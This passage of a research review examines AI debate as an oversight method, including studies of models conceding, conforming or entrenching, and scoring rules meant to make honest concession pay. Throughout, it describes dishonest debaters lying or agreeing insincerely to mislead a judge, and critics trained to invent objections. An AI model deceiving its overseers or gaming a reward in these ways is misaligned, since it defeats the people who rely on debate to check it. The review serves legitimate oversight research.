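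The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. A program that printed the agreed answer would have scored about the same. Jiang and colleagues describe the protocol as largely insensitive to the judge and count this as a strength when the judge is weak. But debate is supposed to help a judge who doesn't yet know whether to trust the models, and a judge who accepts whatever they agree on is assuming they can be trusted.

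The simpler rule of always following the stronger model in each pair, with no discussion and no judge, would also have done better on average, scoring 64.6%. The result varied by pair, with discussion scoring about 8 points lower than following Claude but nearly 3 points higher than following Kimi.

Jiang and colleagues reply with a second experiment, in which they randomly dropped cases until each model was right about half the time, so that always following either model would score around 50%. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in eleven of twelve combinations, and its scores averaged 58.8%. So the discussions contained some information about which answer was right, beyond which model was generally better. The exception is again GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judges scored 34% and 36%. On those questions, the models agreed on the wrong answer far more often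 than on the right one.

The paper attributes the successes to calibration, because *β* was around 0.1 when a model ended a turn with the right answer and around 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one. This is weak evidence, because a model that always reported "high" confidence, which the researchers counted as 75%, would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM's scores are so close to these that it must have reported high confidence in more than nine turns out of ten, whether or not it was right. The paper also counts how often each model switched answers when it was right and when it was wrong, which tests concessions more directly.

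All of these results depend on selecting cases in which one model was right. In practice, two models may start with the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to resolve. If they start with different wrong answers, the formal protocol lets each model switch only to the other's answer, which is also wrong.

### Debaters who are not trying to help

The researchers assume that both models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. In a debate, an honest opponent keeps objecting to a lie until the end. If the opponent can concede, a dishonest model only has to persuade it once, and the judge then sees both models supporting the same false answer.

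The experiments did include some milder pressures on the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Telling one of the models either to flatter its partner and seek quick consensus or to resist agreement changed the result by at most one question out of 126. Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments changed it by at most five questions. The protocol was fairly stable under these pressures, but no model in these tests was told to defend an answer it knew to be false.

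Jiang and colleagues also did not train any model under the protocol. Training could change how the protocol works, because a judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer would reward the models for agreeing, regardless of the answer. There is better evidence about the effects of training in adversarial debate. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a critic, accuracy rose even in runs where the prompt had steered the model towards misaligned behaviour.

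It's also unclear how well people would do as judges. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, debate's poor scores came entirely from small AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges, so these scores may understate what people could learn from the same arguments. People might also be more willing than GPT-4o-mini to reject an answer the debaters agree on, or they might defer just as readily. The paper warns that agreement traps could lead people to rely too heavily on the models.

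### Collaboration without required agreement

Debaters can cooperate without having to agree on an answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to help a judge find mistakes in answers written by older models. Each debater criticised the other supportively and added what the other had missed. It also had to quote its evidence, name a way its own claim might fail, and state its confidence.

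When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B checked GPT-4's answers for errors, the collaborative version scored 86.3 on a scale that rewards catching errors more than it penalizes false alarms. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2, and the competitive version scored 57.3. However, this scale favors a judge that flags errors readily. On the mathematics task, the collaborative scores imply that the judge caught every error but that more than a third of its alarms were false. After competitive debate, it caught about two-thirds of the errors and raised almost as many false alarms per error caught. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the study doesn't show how collaboration helps a weaker judge.

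Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration can never do worse than competition, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. It compares the competitive outcome that misleads the judge most with the collaborative outcome that misleads it least. This assumes that collaborators want the judge to be right, which a supervisor can't take for granted. They also warn of "degenerated collaboration", in which a strong model treats a weaker partner's opinion as correct and becomes less accurate.

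In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic chose its own side and kept it, so it never had to argue for something it believed to be false, and the two models couldn't talk each other into agreement. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than when it heard only from the proposer. The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and further exchanges changed almost nothing.

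But even one critic can lead a judge to do less checking of its own. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the researchers reviewed the judge's correct verdicts for signs that it had checked the answer. They found such signs in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, and in only 16% to 31% with one.

A protocol can also allow a change of answer but treat it as a warning. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended an answer through a few checkable subclaims while a second model challenged the weakest of them. The first model could revise its answer, but the system marked an answer as reliable only if the second model accepted it without revision.

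For comparison, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same exam questions, read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. They ended up agreeing on 95% of the questions and were right on 85.7% of those, compared with 83.3% on the whole set. Their agreement was therefore little help in deciding which answers to trust.

Acceptance without revision could be much more informative. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged a larger model, Sonnet 4.6, on 198 GPQA questions. Sonnet's answers were right 93.5% of the time when Haiku accepted them without revision, and 51.1% of the time otherwise. When Sonnet was instructed to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% of them, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model.

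The same pair failed on Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision but only 25% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, a stronger pair, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's right initial answers, though it also accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones.

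## Whether models concede for good reasons

Letting debaters change their answers helps the judge only if they do so because of the evidence. Several studies have measured how often language models give up right answers and keep wrong ones, mostly by having a few models discuss questions whose answers the researchers know.

These discussions differ from AI debate in that the models cooperate, few of the studies include a judge, and no model gains anything by winning. Each model answers alone, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer, and a majority vote usually decides the group's answer. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The results therefore show how models treat one another's arguments when they have no reason to resist them. They are a fair guide to protocols such as Disagreement Resolution but a poor guide to how debaters trained to win would behave.

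### Right answers lost in discussion

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, researchers formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers repeated this with five random samples and compared the majority vote before and after a two-round discussion.

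Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than one point on each benchmark.

The models also switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen even if they gave up right and wrong answers equally readily, because a group that starts out 80% right has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. At equal rates, losses would outnumber corrections by four to one even if every switch from a wrong answer landed on the right one. Testing whether models give way more readily when they are right requires measuring the share of right answers they abandon separately from the share of wrong ones.

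In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave ten copies of the same model a problem and let each revise its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine copies' answers and reasoning. For comparison, they also ran a version in which each copy saw only its own previous answer, and another in which it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of the group's vote after the last revision. The last two show how often, in that revision, copies that read their peers' answers changed a right answer to a wrong one or corrected a wrong one.

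| Problems | Model | Read peers | Read unrelated reasoning | Saw only own answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
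| MMLU | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Reading the peers' answers never gave the best result, though for Llama the differences could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen answering once scored 25.6%, and the group scored 58.8% after discussion. The group scored slightly higher without discussion, so the gain came from voting and having another try. Without the two comparisons, discussion would have seemed to cause the gain.

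The last two columns resemble the true-side and false-side concession rates, *w* and *r*, but they also include copies whose peers agreed with them, and a move from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a correction.

Many of the lost answers resulted from asking the model to look again, rather than from concessions to its peers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen lost 6.9% of its right answers after reading its peers, 6.2% after seeing only its own work, and 7.1% after reading unrelated reasoning. A second look also accounted for most of the rise in agreement among Shu's judges.

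Ministral's 70% on GSM-Hard reflects a different kind of failure. Only about a quarter of its answers matched the most common answer among its peers, and the copies agreed with one another less than when they worked alone. They were losing track of the problem more than giving in to a rival answer. In a debate, a model like this might retract a correct claim without accepting anything its opponent had said. The group solved a problem without discussion but failed with it 100 times. In 96 of those cases, at least one copy had started the discussion with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had.

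The researchers also nearly mistook a technical fault for a change of mind. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82% of Ministral's final answers on the MMLU questions were unreadable, because reading its peers' answers made it write longer replies that hit the limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed the problem, and the table uses those results.

### Agreement can hide errors without any caving

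A model can follow the majority without giving up correct answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5 32B, its answers matched the peer majority 95.4% of the time, the highest figure in the study. They describe this as amplified sycophancy, but the copies of the model abandoned none of their correct answers in that round. By then the copies agreed with one another 96.5% of the time, so a copy that kept its own answer usually matched the majority anyway.

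Discussion still lowered the group's score, to 58.6% from 63.0% when the copies revised alone. At least one copy had the right answer to 59.9% of the problems after discussion, compared with 70.0% without it. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern on the MMLU questions, with 74.3% after discussion and 87.7% without it.

This loss of variety matters for AI debate because a judge who relies on the debaters can hardly choose an answer that neither of them still defends. It also persists when each model reads fewer peers. Copies of the smaller Qwen followed the majority 73% of the time on GSM-Hard and 86% on MMLU when each read nine peers, and 69% and 77% of the time when each read two.

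There is less evidence about recent frontier models. Sedoc and colleagues found that copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed almost unanimously, which suggests the convergence isn't limited to small models, but their comparison doesn't show how often a copy gave up a right answer.

### Human feedback is not the whole cause

A common explanation for caving is that developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* suggests this may be why the models in its experiments gave up right answers. If so, a model without this training should resist its peers better.

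Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and with high confidence on its own, then showed it arguments for a particular wrong answer. Three other models had written these arguments in advance, so there was no live discussion.

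The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B flipped to the wrong answer on 76% of 400 questions. The researchers counted a flip when the model's internal activity just before it answered was closer to its usual pattern for the wrong answer than to its usual pattern for the right one.

They then compared base and fine-tuned versions from four model families, presenting the arguments in three ways. The base model flipped at least as often as the fine-tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Mistral, whose base model still flipped on 58% and 96% of questions.

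So a model can learn to follow a group without any human feedback. One possible reason is that a base model continues a text plausibly, and after three speakers in a row have answered A, another A is plausible. Fine-tuning seems to reduce the habit overall, but the comparison covers the entire process, so human feedback could still strengthen the habit if another part of fine-tuning weakened it more. The models also had to name an option immediately, and a debater that can reason before it replies might hold out better.

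### Separating conformity from obstinacy

Studies that count only lost answers can't show whether a model also clings to wrong ones. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured both tendencies in the same discussions. Five copies of a model answered a question, and each then read the answer of one other copy. Where the two answers differed, the researchers recorded:

- *conformity*, how often a copy adopted the other's answer;
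- *obstinacy*, how often it repeated its own.

The two figures need not add up to 100%, because a copy can also give a third answer.

The standard instructions tell a model which answer was its own. The researchers suspected that this label affected the result, so they also ran a version that presented both answers, in random order, as the opinions of unnamed agents. They tested five models on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for questions from a professional medicine exam.

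| Model | Conformity, labelled | Obstinacy, labelled | Conformity, unlabelled | Obstinacy, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The larger Qwen model was paired with a copy of itself. It adopted the copy's answer four times out of five when labels showed which answer was its own, and about half the time when they didn't. The copy should have been right about as often as the model, so the label was a poor reason to defer.

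Across five models and four benchmarks, removing the labels lowered conformity in 17 of 20 cases and raised obstinacy in 18. Mistral was the main exception. On school mathematics with labels, it repeated its own answer 53.5% of the time and adopted the other answer 23.3%. Without labels, it became less obstinate and more conformist.

Choi and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of belief. Before reading the other answer, a copy gives some amount of belief to each possible answer. Call the amounts *b*(own) and *b*(peer) for the two answers in dispute. Reading the two answers adds a weight to each, *w*(own) and *w*(peer). The copy then picks an answer at random in proportion to the totals. If *T* is the sum over all possible answers,

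conformity = (*b*(peer) + *w*(peer)) / *T*

obstinacy = (*b*(own) + *w*(own)) / *T*.

Suppose a copy gives 6 units of belief to its own answer, 3 to its peer's and 1 to a third answer. If reading adds 1 unit to its own answer and 6 to its peer's, it adopts the peer's answer with probability 9/17, or 53%, even though it initially favoured its own two to one. If reading adds 3.5 units to each, the probability drops to 38%. Hiding the labels makes the two added weights equal, so any remaining difference between conformity and obstinacy reflects what the copy believed beforehand.

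The model gives a sound objection no more weight than a bad one from the same speaker. This is a strange assumption if the aim is to find out whether reasons matter, but the model reproduced the observed rates reasonably well in the three cases the researchers report.

Conformity and obstinacy also don't measure which model was right. A model that always recognised the right answer would still adopt its peer's answer in about half of their disagreements, because the peer would be right that often. The even split in the last two columns could therefore come from excellent judgement or from choosing at random.

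### Both sides expect to win

Models behave very differently when each has a side to defend. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each round, both debaters privately estimated their chance of winning.

If two opponents are well calibrated, their estimated chances of winning should add up to about 100%. But the average debater put its chance at 73% at first and at 83% by the last round. In 62% of debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher. Debaters grew more confident even against an identical copy of themselves. They also grew more confident, though by less, when the researchers had told them their chance was exactly 50%.

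Of these studies, this one is the closest to AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, and it suggests that debaters grow more confident after hearing the other side, which would leave them little reason to concede. But policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the study can't show whether the debaters were holding on to false claims. A debater may also expect to persuade a judge of something it doesn't believe.

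### Why one model can show both faults

Differences in instructions may partly explain why models give in too easily in one experiment and grow overconfident in another. In the discussion studies, a model is told to use the other agents' reasoning as advice, or to consider their opinions, and then to give an "updated" answer, which encourages it to change its answer. A debater with an assigned side is told to defend it. In both cases, the model may be responding mostly to the prompt and only a little to the evidence.

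The same model can also be prone to both caving and entrenchment. In the belief model of Choi and colleagues, a large *w*(peer) makes a copy abandon right and wrong answers alike, while a large *w*(own) makes it keep both. Neither weight makes it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that puts too much weight on who is speaking will cave when that weight favours the opponent and hold its position when it favours itself. Mistral leaned slightly towards its peer on one benchmark and strongly towards itself on another.

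Both faults can appear in the same discussion. On GSM-Hard, Ministral lost most of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. Not every failure to correct was necessarily stubbornness, since in some cases no peer may have had the right answer. But the concessions of a debater with rates like these would mislead the judge, because it would be more likely to abandon a true claim than a false one.

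Making a model more or less agreeable therefore tends to reduce one fault while increasing the other. Only a remedy that makes the model respond more to the arguments' merits can lower *w* without lowering *r* by as much.

### Hiding who said what

Hiding the labels comes closest to such a remedy. Choi and colleagues also measured how often a copy switched from the right answer to a wrong one after meeting a wrong peer, and how often a copy switched from a wrong answer to the right one after meeting a right peer. For the larger Qwen model on the medical questions, hiding the labels cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 64% and the rate of switching to the right one by only 15%.

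Caving therefore fell sharply while entrenchment rose a little. Because *w* shrank much more than *r*, a change of answer became a better sign that the original answer had been wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common among the disagreements, the odds that a switching copy had been wrong rise by a factor of 0.851/0.357, or about 2.4. Results for most other models and benchmarks moved in the same direction, usually by less.

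Even so, the groups' final accuracy hardly changed. The researchers say their theory predicts this, since hiding a name adds no new evidence. But this assumes that good arguments carry no extra weight, so hiding names might still help debaters that can recognise a good argument.

Anonymity would also be awkward in a debate where each side has to answer for its earlier statements, because a debater can't defend or withdraw a claim without knowing the claim is its own. A protocol could instead have a fresh copy of the debater read the disputed point, with names removed, and decide which side has the better case. If the debater refuses to concede but its fresh copy consistently sides with the opponent, the judge has some reason to suspect entrenchment.

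### Mixing agreeable and combative models

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tried to adjust agreeableness directly, using eight sets of instructions. These ranged from "troublemaker", which told a model to put accuracy first even if it had to disagree, to "peacemaker", which made pleasing the other agents its main goal. Two or three debaters, drawn from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, discussed exam and common-sense questions for five rounds. In some versions, a judge chose between their answers.

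Pairs of two peacemakers generally did worst, and even the best combinations of roles did only slightly better than pairs without roles. On the common-sense questions, pairs of Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their roles, compared with 83.6% without roles. A Qwen paired with a Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without roles. A Qwen answering alone scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

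The researchers recommend mixing agents that resist with agents that can be persuaded, but the evidence is weak. They picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations after seeing the scores, so an improvement of a point or less could easily be luck. The Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were troublemakers rather than a mix. The troublemaker's instructions also ask for honesty, not unconditional opposition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one debater must never concede.

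The study's main measure also mixes the two faults. It counts a "disagreement collapse" whenever at least one debater starts with the right answer and the group fails to agree on it. That includes cases where a debater gave in and cases where both kept their answers to the end. Without a judge, collapse rates for pairs ranged from 55% to 86%. With a judge, they ranged from 36% to 46%, but the judge had to choose an answer, so lasting disagreement could no longer count as a failure.

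As a second measure, GPT-5-mini rated how sycophantic each debater had been. These ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the debater gave up right answers. A high correlation was likely from the start, because the rating instructions included changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy.

Accuracy stayed nearly the same whether the judge was instructed to insist on correct answers or to please the debaters.

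### Keeping one dissenter

A single model arguing for the right answer can prevent most flips to the wrong one. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of the three models arguing for the wrong answer with one arguing for the right answer, the share of questions on which Llama flipped fell from 76% to 5%. The drop was between 54 and 73 percentage points for all three ways of presenting the arguments.

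When the dissenter gave no argument and only said that it disagreed and named the right answer, Llama still flipped on only 13% of questions. A good argument helped Llama keep the right answer, but most of the improvement came from the lack of unanimity among the others, which had little to do with the question itself.

The experiment also can't show how a dissenter affects entrenchment, because it used only questions that Llama had answered correctly. If Llama had been wrong, a single dissenter repeating its mistake might have been just as effective at stopping it from accepting a correction.

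When one of two debaters concedes, no debater is left to dissent. If the judge is a language model, it may respond to unanimous debaters much as Llama responded to unanimous peers. This is a reason to keep an opponent in the debate, even one with weak arguments.

### Warning models about their peers

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discuss a user's claim over five rounds. Before the discussion, the researchers measured how often each model endorsed a user's claim that conflicted with its own answer. They then told every model how its peers ranked on this measure, as information about whom to trust.

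The rankings raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Without them, accuracy declined as the discussion went on. Calculating the rankings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so they would be useful when those answers are unknown.

However, the user's claim was false in every test, so a group that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models became more discerning or just more suspicious. The tests also measured deference to a user, and a model that flatters users may not defer to other models to the same degree.

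### Stated confidence and private first answers

Asking debaters how sure they were was of little use in the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, because their stated confidence was barely related to whether they were right. Before any discussion, between 79% and 96% of each model's ratings were exactly 100 out of 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17. After discussing GSM-Hard problems, the Ministral copies reported an average confidence of 98%, but only 14% of them were right.

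Discussion made the ratings even less informative. When copies of Qwen worked alone to revise their answers to the MMLU questions, those with the right answer were 4.2 points more confident than those with a wrong one. When they revised after reading their peers' responses, the gap was 1.4 points. With so small a gap, the ratings would give almost no help to a debater that defers to high confidence, or to a judge, in telling right answers from wrong ones. These were small models, and the remedy might work with better-calibrated ones.

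Another common safeguard is to have each model answer privately before the discussion. Nearly all of these studies did this and the models still gave in, so it doesn't solve the problem. Shorter discussions may help a little. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* found that sycophancy grew in later rounds and recommends stopping after two or three, and the label effect measured by Choi and colleagues was stronger in the second round than in the first. But stopping early leaves fewer rounds to correct mistakes, and in the GSM-Hard experiment Qwen's accuracy was still rising in the last round.

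A private first answer is more useful as a record for the judge. When discussion led the Ministral group to fail a problem it could otherwise solve, the right answer was nearly always among the first replies. Showing the judge those replies alongside the final ones would not make the debaters less likely to change their answers, but the judge could see which answers they had dropped and ask what argument had persuaded them.

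## Whether rewards can make honest concession pay

The models in those discussions had no reward at stake. In training, a debater learns to concede when conceding earns more reward than arguing. A good protocol would therefore reward a debater more for conceding a false claim than for defending it, and less for conceding a true one, even though the judge often can't tell whether a claim is true.

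### How to read a conceded objection

OpenAI's claim-and-objection rules left part of this problem open. The OpenAI team was fairly sure the judge should not simply trust whatever both debaters accept, but had no better rule.

Suppose Alice is honest and has a 90% chance of winning. Bob then raises a false objection to one of her subclaims. The objection is confusing, so her chance falls to 85% if she challenges it. If she concedes it, the rest of her case gives her an 88% chance, so she concedes, and the judge records a falsehood as agreed. Bob's chance has risen from 10% to 12%, which gives him a reason to raise more objections like it.

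The judge could respond by giving conceded objections less weight. But then conceding hurts Alice less, so she concedes more false objections, and the judge should give her concessions even less weight.

For example, suppose Alice faces 50 true objections and 50 false ones over many debates. She concedes all the true ones, because she would almost certainly lose if she disputed them. Her chance of winning a dispute about a false one is spread evenly between 70% and 95%, and she concedes whenever conceding gives her a better chance than disputing.

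| Alice's chance of winning after a concession | False objections she concedes | Share of conceded objections that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 of 50 | 44% |
| 88% | 36 of 50 | 42% |
| 80% | 20 of 50 | 29% |
| 70% | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Her concessions become fully reliable only when the judge lowers her chance by 20 points for each one. That is far too much for a small mistake like the one Bob pointed out about duplicates, and a judge who weighed the mistake on its merits would hardly lower her chance at all. A reading of concessions between these two may fit how the debaters behave, but to find it the judge would need to know how often objections are false and how hard each is to refute.

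### Why nobody concedes a zero-sum debate

Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, and a debater that concedes the whole question loses. A debater with probability *p* of winning can expect 2*p* − 1 if it continues and −1 if it concedes, so continuing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If the judge makes mistakes, *p* is above zero whether the debater is right or wrong, so zero-sum training pushes both *r* and *w* towards zero. Consistent with this, the DeepMind critic conceded often early in training and rarely later.

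A debater that never concedes doesn't necessarily win. If every false argument has a refutation the judge will recognise, and the debate is long enough, the honest debater eventually makes a point the liar can't answer. Concession would then only save time. But if the liar can always find a plausible reply, the verdict may depend on who speaks last. A liar who continues then has perhaps an even chance of winning, whereas conceding would guarantee a loss.

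### Taking points for refuted claims

Another approach is to score every exchange separately. After each reply, the judge decides whether it refutes the previous statement. If it does, the debater who replied gains a point and the opponent loses one. One might hope that a debater with no honest reply left would concede to avoid losing more points.

Alignment researchers discussing such rules on an online forum found a flaw in this one. If Bob concedes, his score stays the same. If he tells a convincing lie, he gains a point, which he loses only if Alice refutes the lie. At worst, he ends up with the same score as if he had conceded, so he might as well try lying.

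The rule's proponent therefore wanted a refuted debater to lose two points while the opponent still gained only one, which means the game is no longer zero-sum. More generally, let the penalty be *L* points and let *q* be the probability that Alice refutes Bob's lie. Ignoring any later replies, the lie earns him on average

1 − *Lq*,

so he does better to concede if *q* is greater than 1/*L*. With a penalty of two points, she must catch more than half of his lies. With five points, one in five is enough.

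A heavy penalty also discourages true objections, because the opponent may answer them with a convincing falsehood. If this happens with probability *s*, an honest objection earns 1 − *Ls*. The rule encourages true objections and discourages lies only when

*s* < 1/*L* < *q*.

If Alice would refute 60% of lies, and false replies would defeat 30% of true objections, any penalty between about 1.7 and 3.3 points works. No penalty works if both rates are 60%.

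In the worst case, every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply. Alice could then open with a lie, and Bob would have reason to concede, because if he refuted it truthfully, she could refute him with another lie and both would score −1. No scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only stable outcome in this case, since true and false statements fare equally well. The rule's proponent accepted that its advantage over zero-sum scoring depended on odd assumptions, but still hoped that debaters in training would find honest refutations more easily than dishonest ones.

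An advantage of the rule is that neither debater ever has to lie. If developers could reliably detect deliberate deception inside a model, they could penalise it in both debaters. In a debate with assigned sides, the same penalty would stop one debater from arguing its assigned side.

### Paying for another round

A protocol can also charge a debater for continuing. With a fee of *k* points in the zero-sum game above, a debater does better to concede when

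2*p* − 1 − *k* < −1, or *p* < *k*/2.

A fee of 0.2 points leads a debater to concede when its chance of winning, *p*, is below 10%. But *p* is the chance of persuading the judge, not of being right, so an honest debater might also concede when it can't locate the flaw in an opposing argument.

A fee for challenging Bob's false objection would give Alice even more reason to concede it. Suppose instead that the fee is for raising the objection and is equivalent to three percentage points of winning chance. The objection would have raised Bob's chance from 10% to 12%, but the fee leaves him effectively at 9%, so he does better to keep quiet. The same fee would also deter debaters from raising honest objections that would improve their chances by less than three points.

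Fees could also discourage arguments that never reach anything the judge can check. In a version that a member of the OpenAI team described, the judge doesn't trust a disputed claim by default. A debater who wants to establish it pays to examine one of the statements supporting it, then one of the statements supporting that, and so on. A debater with a sound argument soon reaches something the judge can check and wins, while one with a circular argument keeps paying until it runs out of rounds and loses. If neither debater pays, the judge trusts neither answer, so the honest debater can decline to pursue a circular argument without appearing to accept it.

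A related proposal replaces the fee with a bet. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance of winning a dispute. The judge could sell each of them a ticket for 60 points, give the winner 100, and keep the remaining 20. If a point stands for a minute of the judge's time and hearing the dispute takes 15 minutes, those 20 points make the dispute worth hearing. If Alice puts her chance at 90% and Bob puts his at 10%, nothing is left over, so the judge skips the dispute and treats Alice's claim as 90% likely. Bob has mostly conceded the dispute without having to say so. The debaters also have a reason to settle their differences privately, because the judge profits from any that remain.

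The odds still depend on what the judge would believe. Current models may also be too confident for the bets to save much time. In the policy debates described earlier, debaters initially put their chances of winning at 73% on average. If both sides bet at 73%, the judge would collect 46 surplus points and hear any dispute that took less than 46 minutes.

### Critics that are free to agree

Experiments in 2026 tested a critic that chooses its own side. The coding and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues belong to the same study as *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) that adds mathematics problems.

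The table shows how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of answer. A perfect judge would score 1. In the last two columns, the judge heard no critic, and the proposer either argued further for its answer or only stated it.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Critic and rebuttals | Critic, no rebuttals | Proposer argues alone | Answer only |
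|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
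| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in the other four, never by more than 0.05. But debaters couldn't change position after the opening, so they couldn't use the rebuttals to withdraw a mistake. The result suggests that continuing to defend fixed positions is pointless, but it doesn't show whether rebuttals would help if debaters could retract claims.

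The critic's apparent benefit for gpt-oss on mathematics is less convincing than its benefit for the stronger pairs, because the gpt-oss judge did just as well with the answer alone. In this case, the critic mostly offset the harm from the proposer's extra arguments.

When the critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. DeepMind's critic, which was rewarded in training only for opposing, learned to invent objections to right answers. Wrong endorsements are also hard for the judge to correct. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since critics tend to fail on hard ones.

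Elasky and colleagues did not train any of these models, so the results show how a critic behaves when it has nothing to gain by disagreeing. In a comment on the post, they describe the reward they plan to use in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise.

Suppose each of these rewards and penalties is one point, and the judge always recognises the truth. If Bob thinks Alice's answer is wrong with probability *x*, he expects 2*x* − 1 points from objecting and −*x* from agreeing, so he should object whenever *x* is more than one third. Without the penalty for shared mistakes, he should object only when *x* is more than one half. The penalty makes him more cautious about agreeing, but in both cases he can agree when he is fairly sure the answer is right.

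The penalty requires someone to know that the agreed answer is wrong. Developers can check this on problems with an answer key, but otherwise they have to rely on the judge. If the judge accepts whatever the debaters agree on, the penalty never applies.

Elasky and colleagues also tried having two debaters each propose an answer, but abandoned the idea early. If the judge scored each debater only on the quality of its own answer, neither had a reason to engage with the other's. A reward that removes the conflict between debaters may therefore also remove their criticism of each other.

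### Agreement as a tactic

Training can also teach a critic to agree insincerely. In 2026, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic spoke last and was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution.

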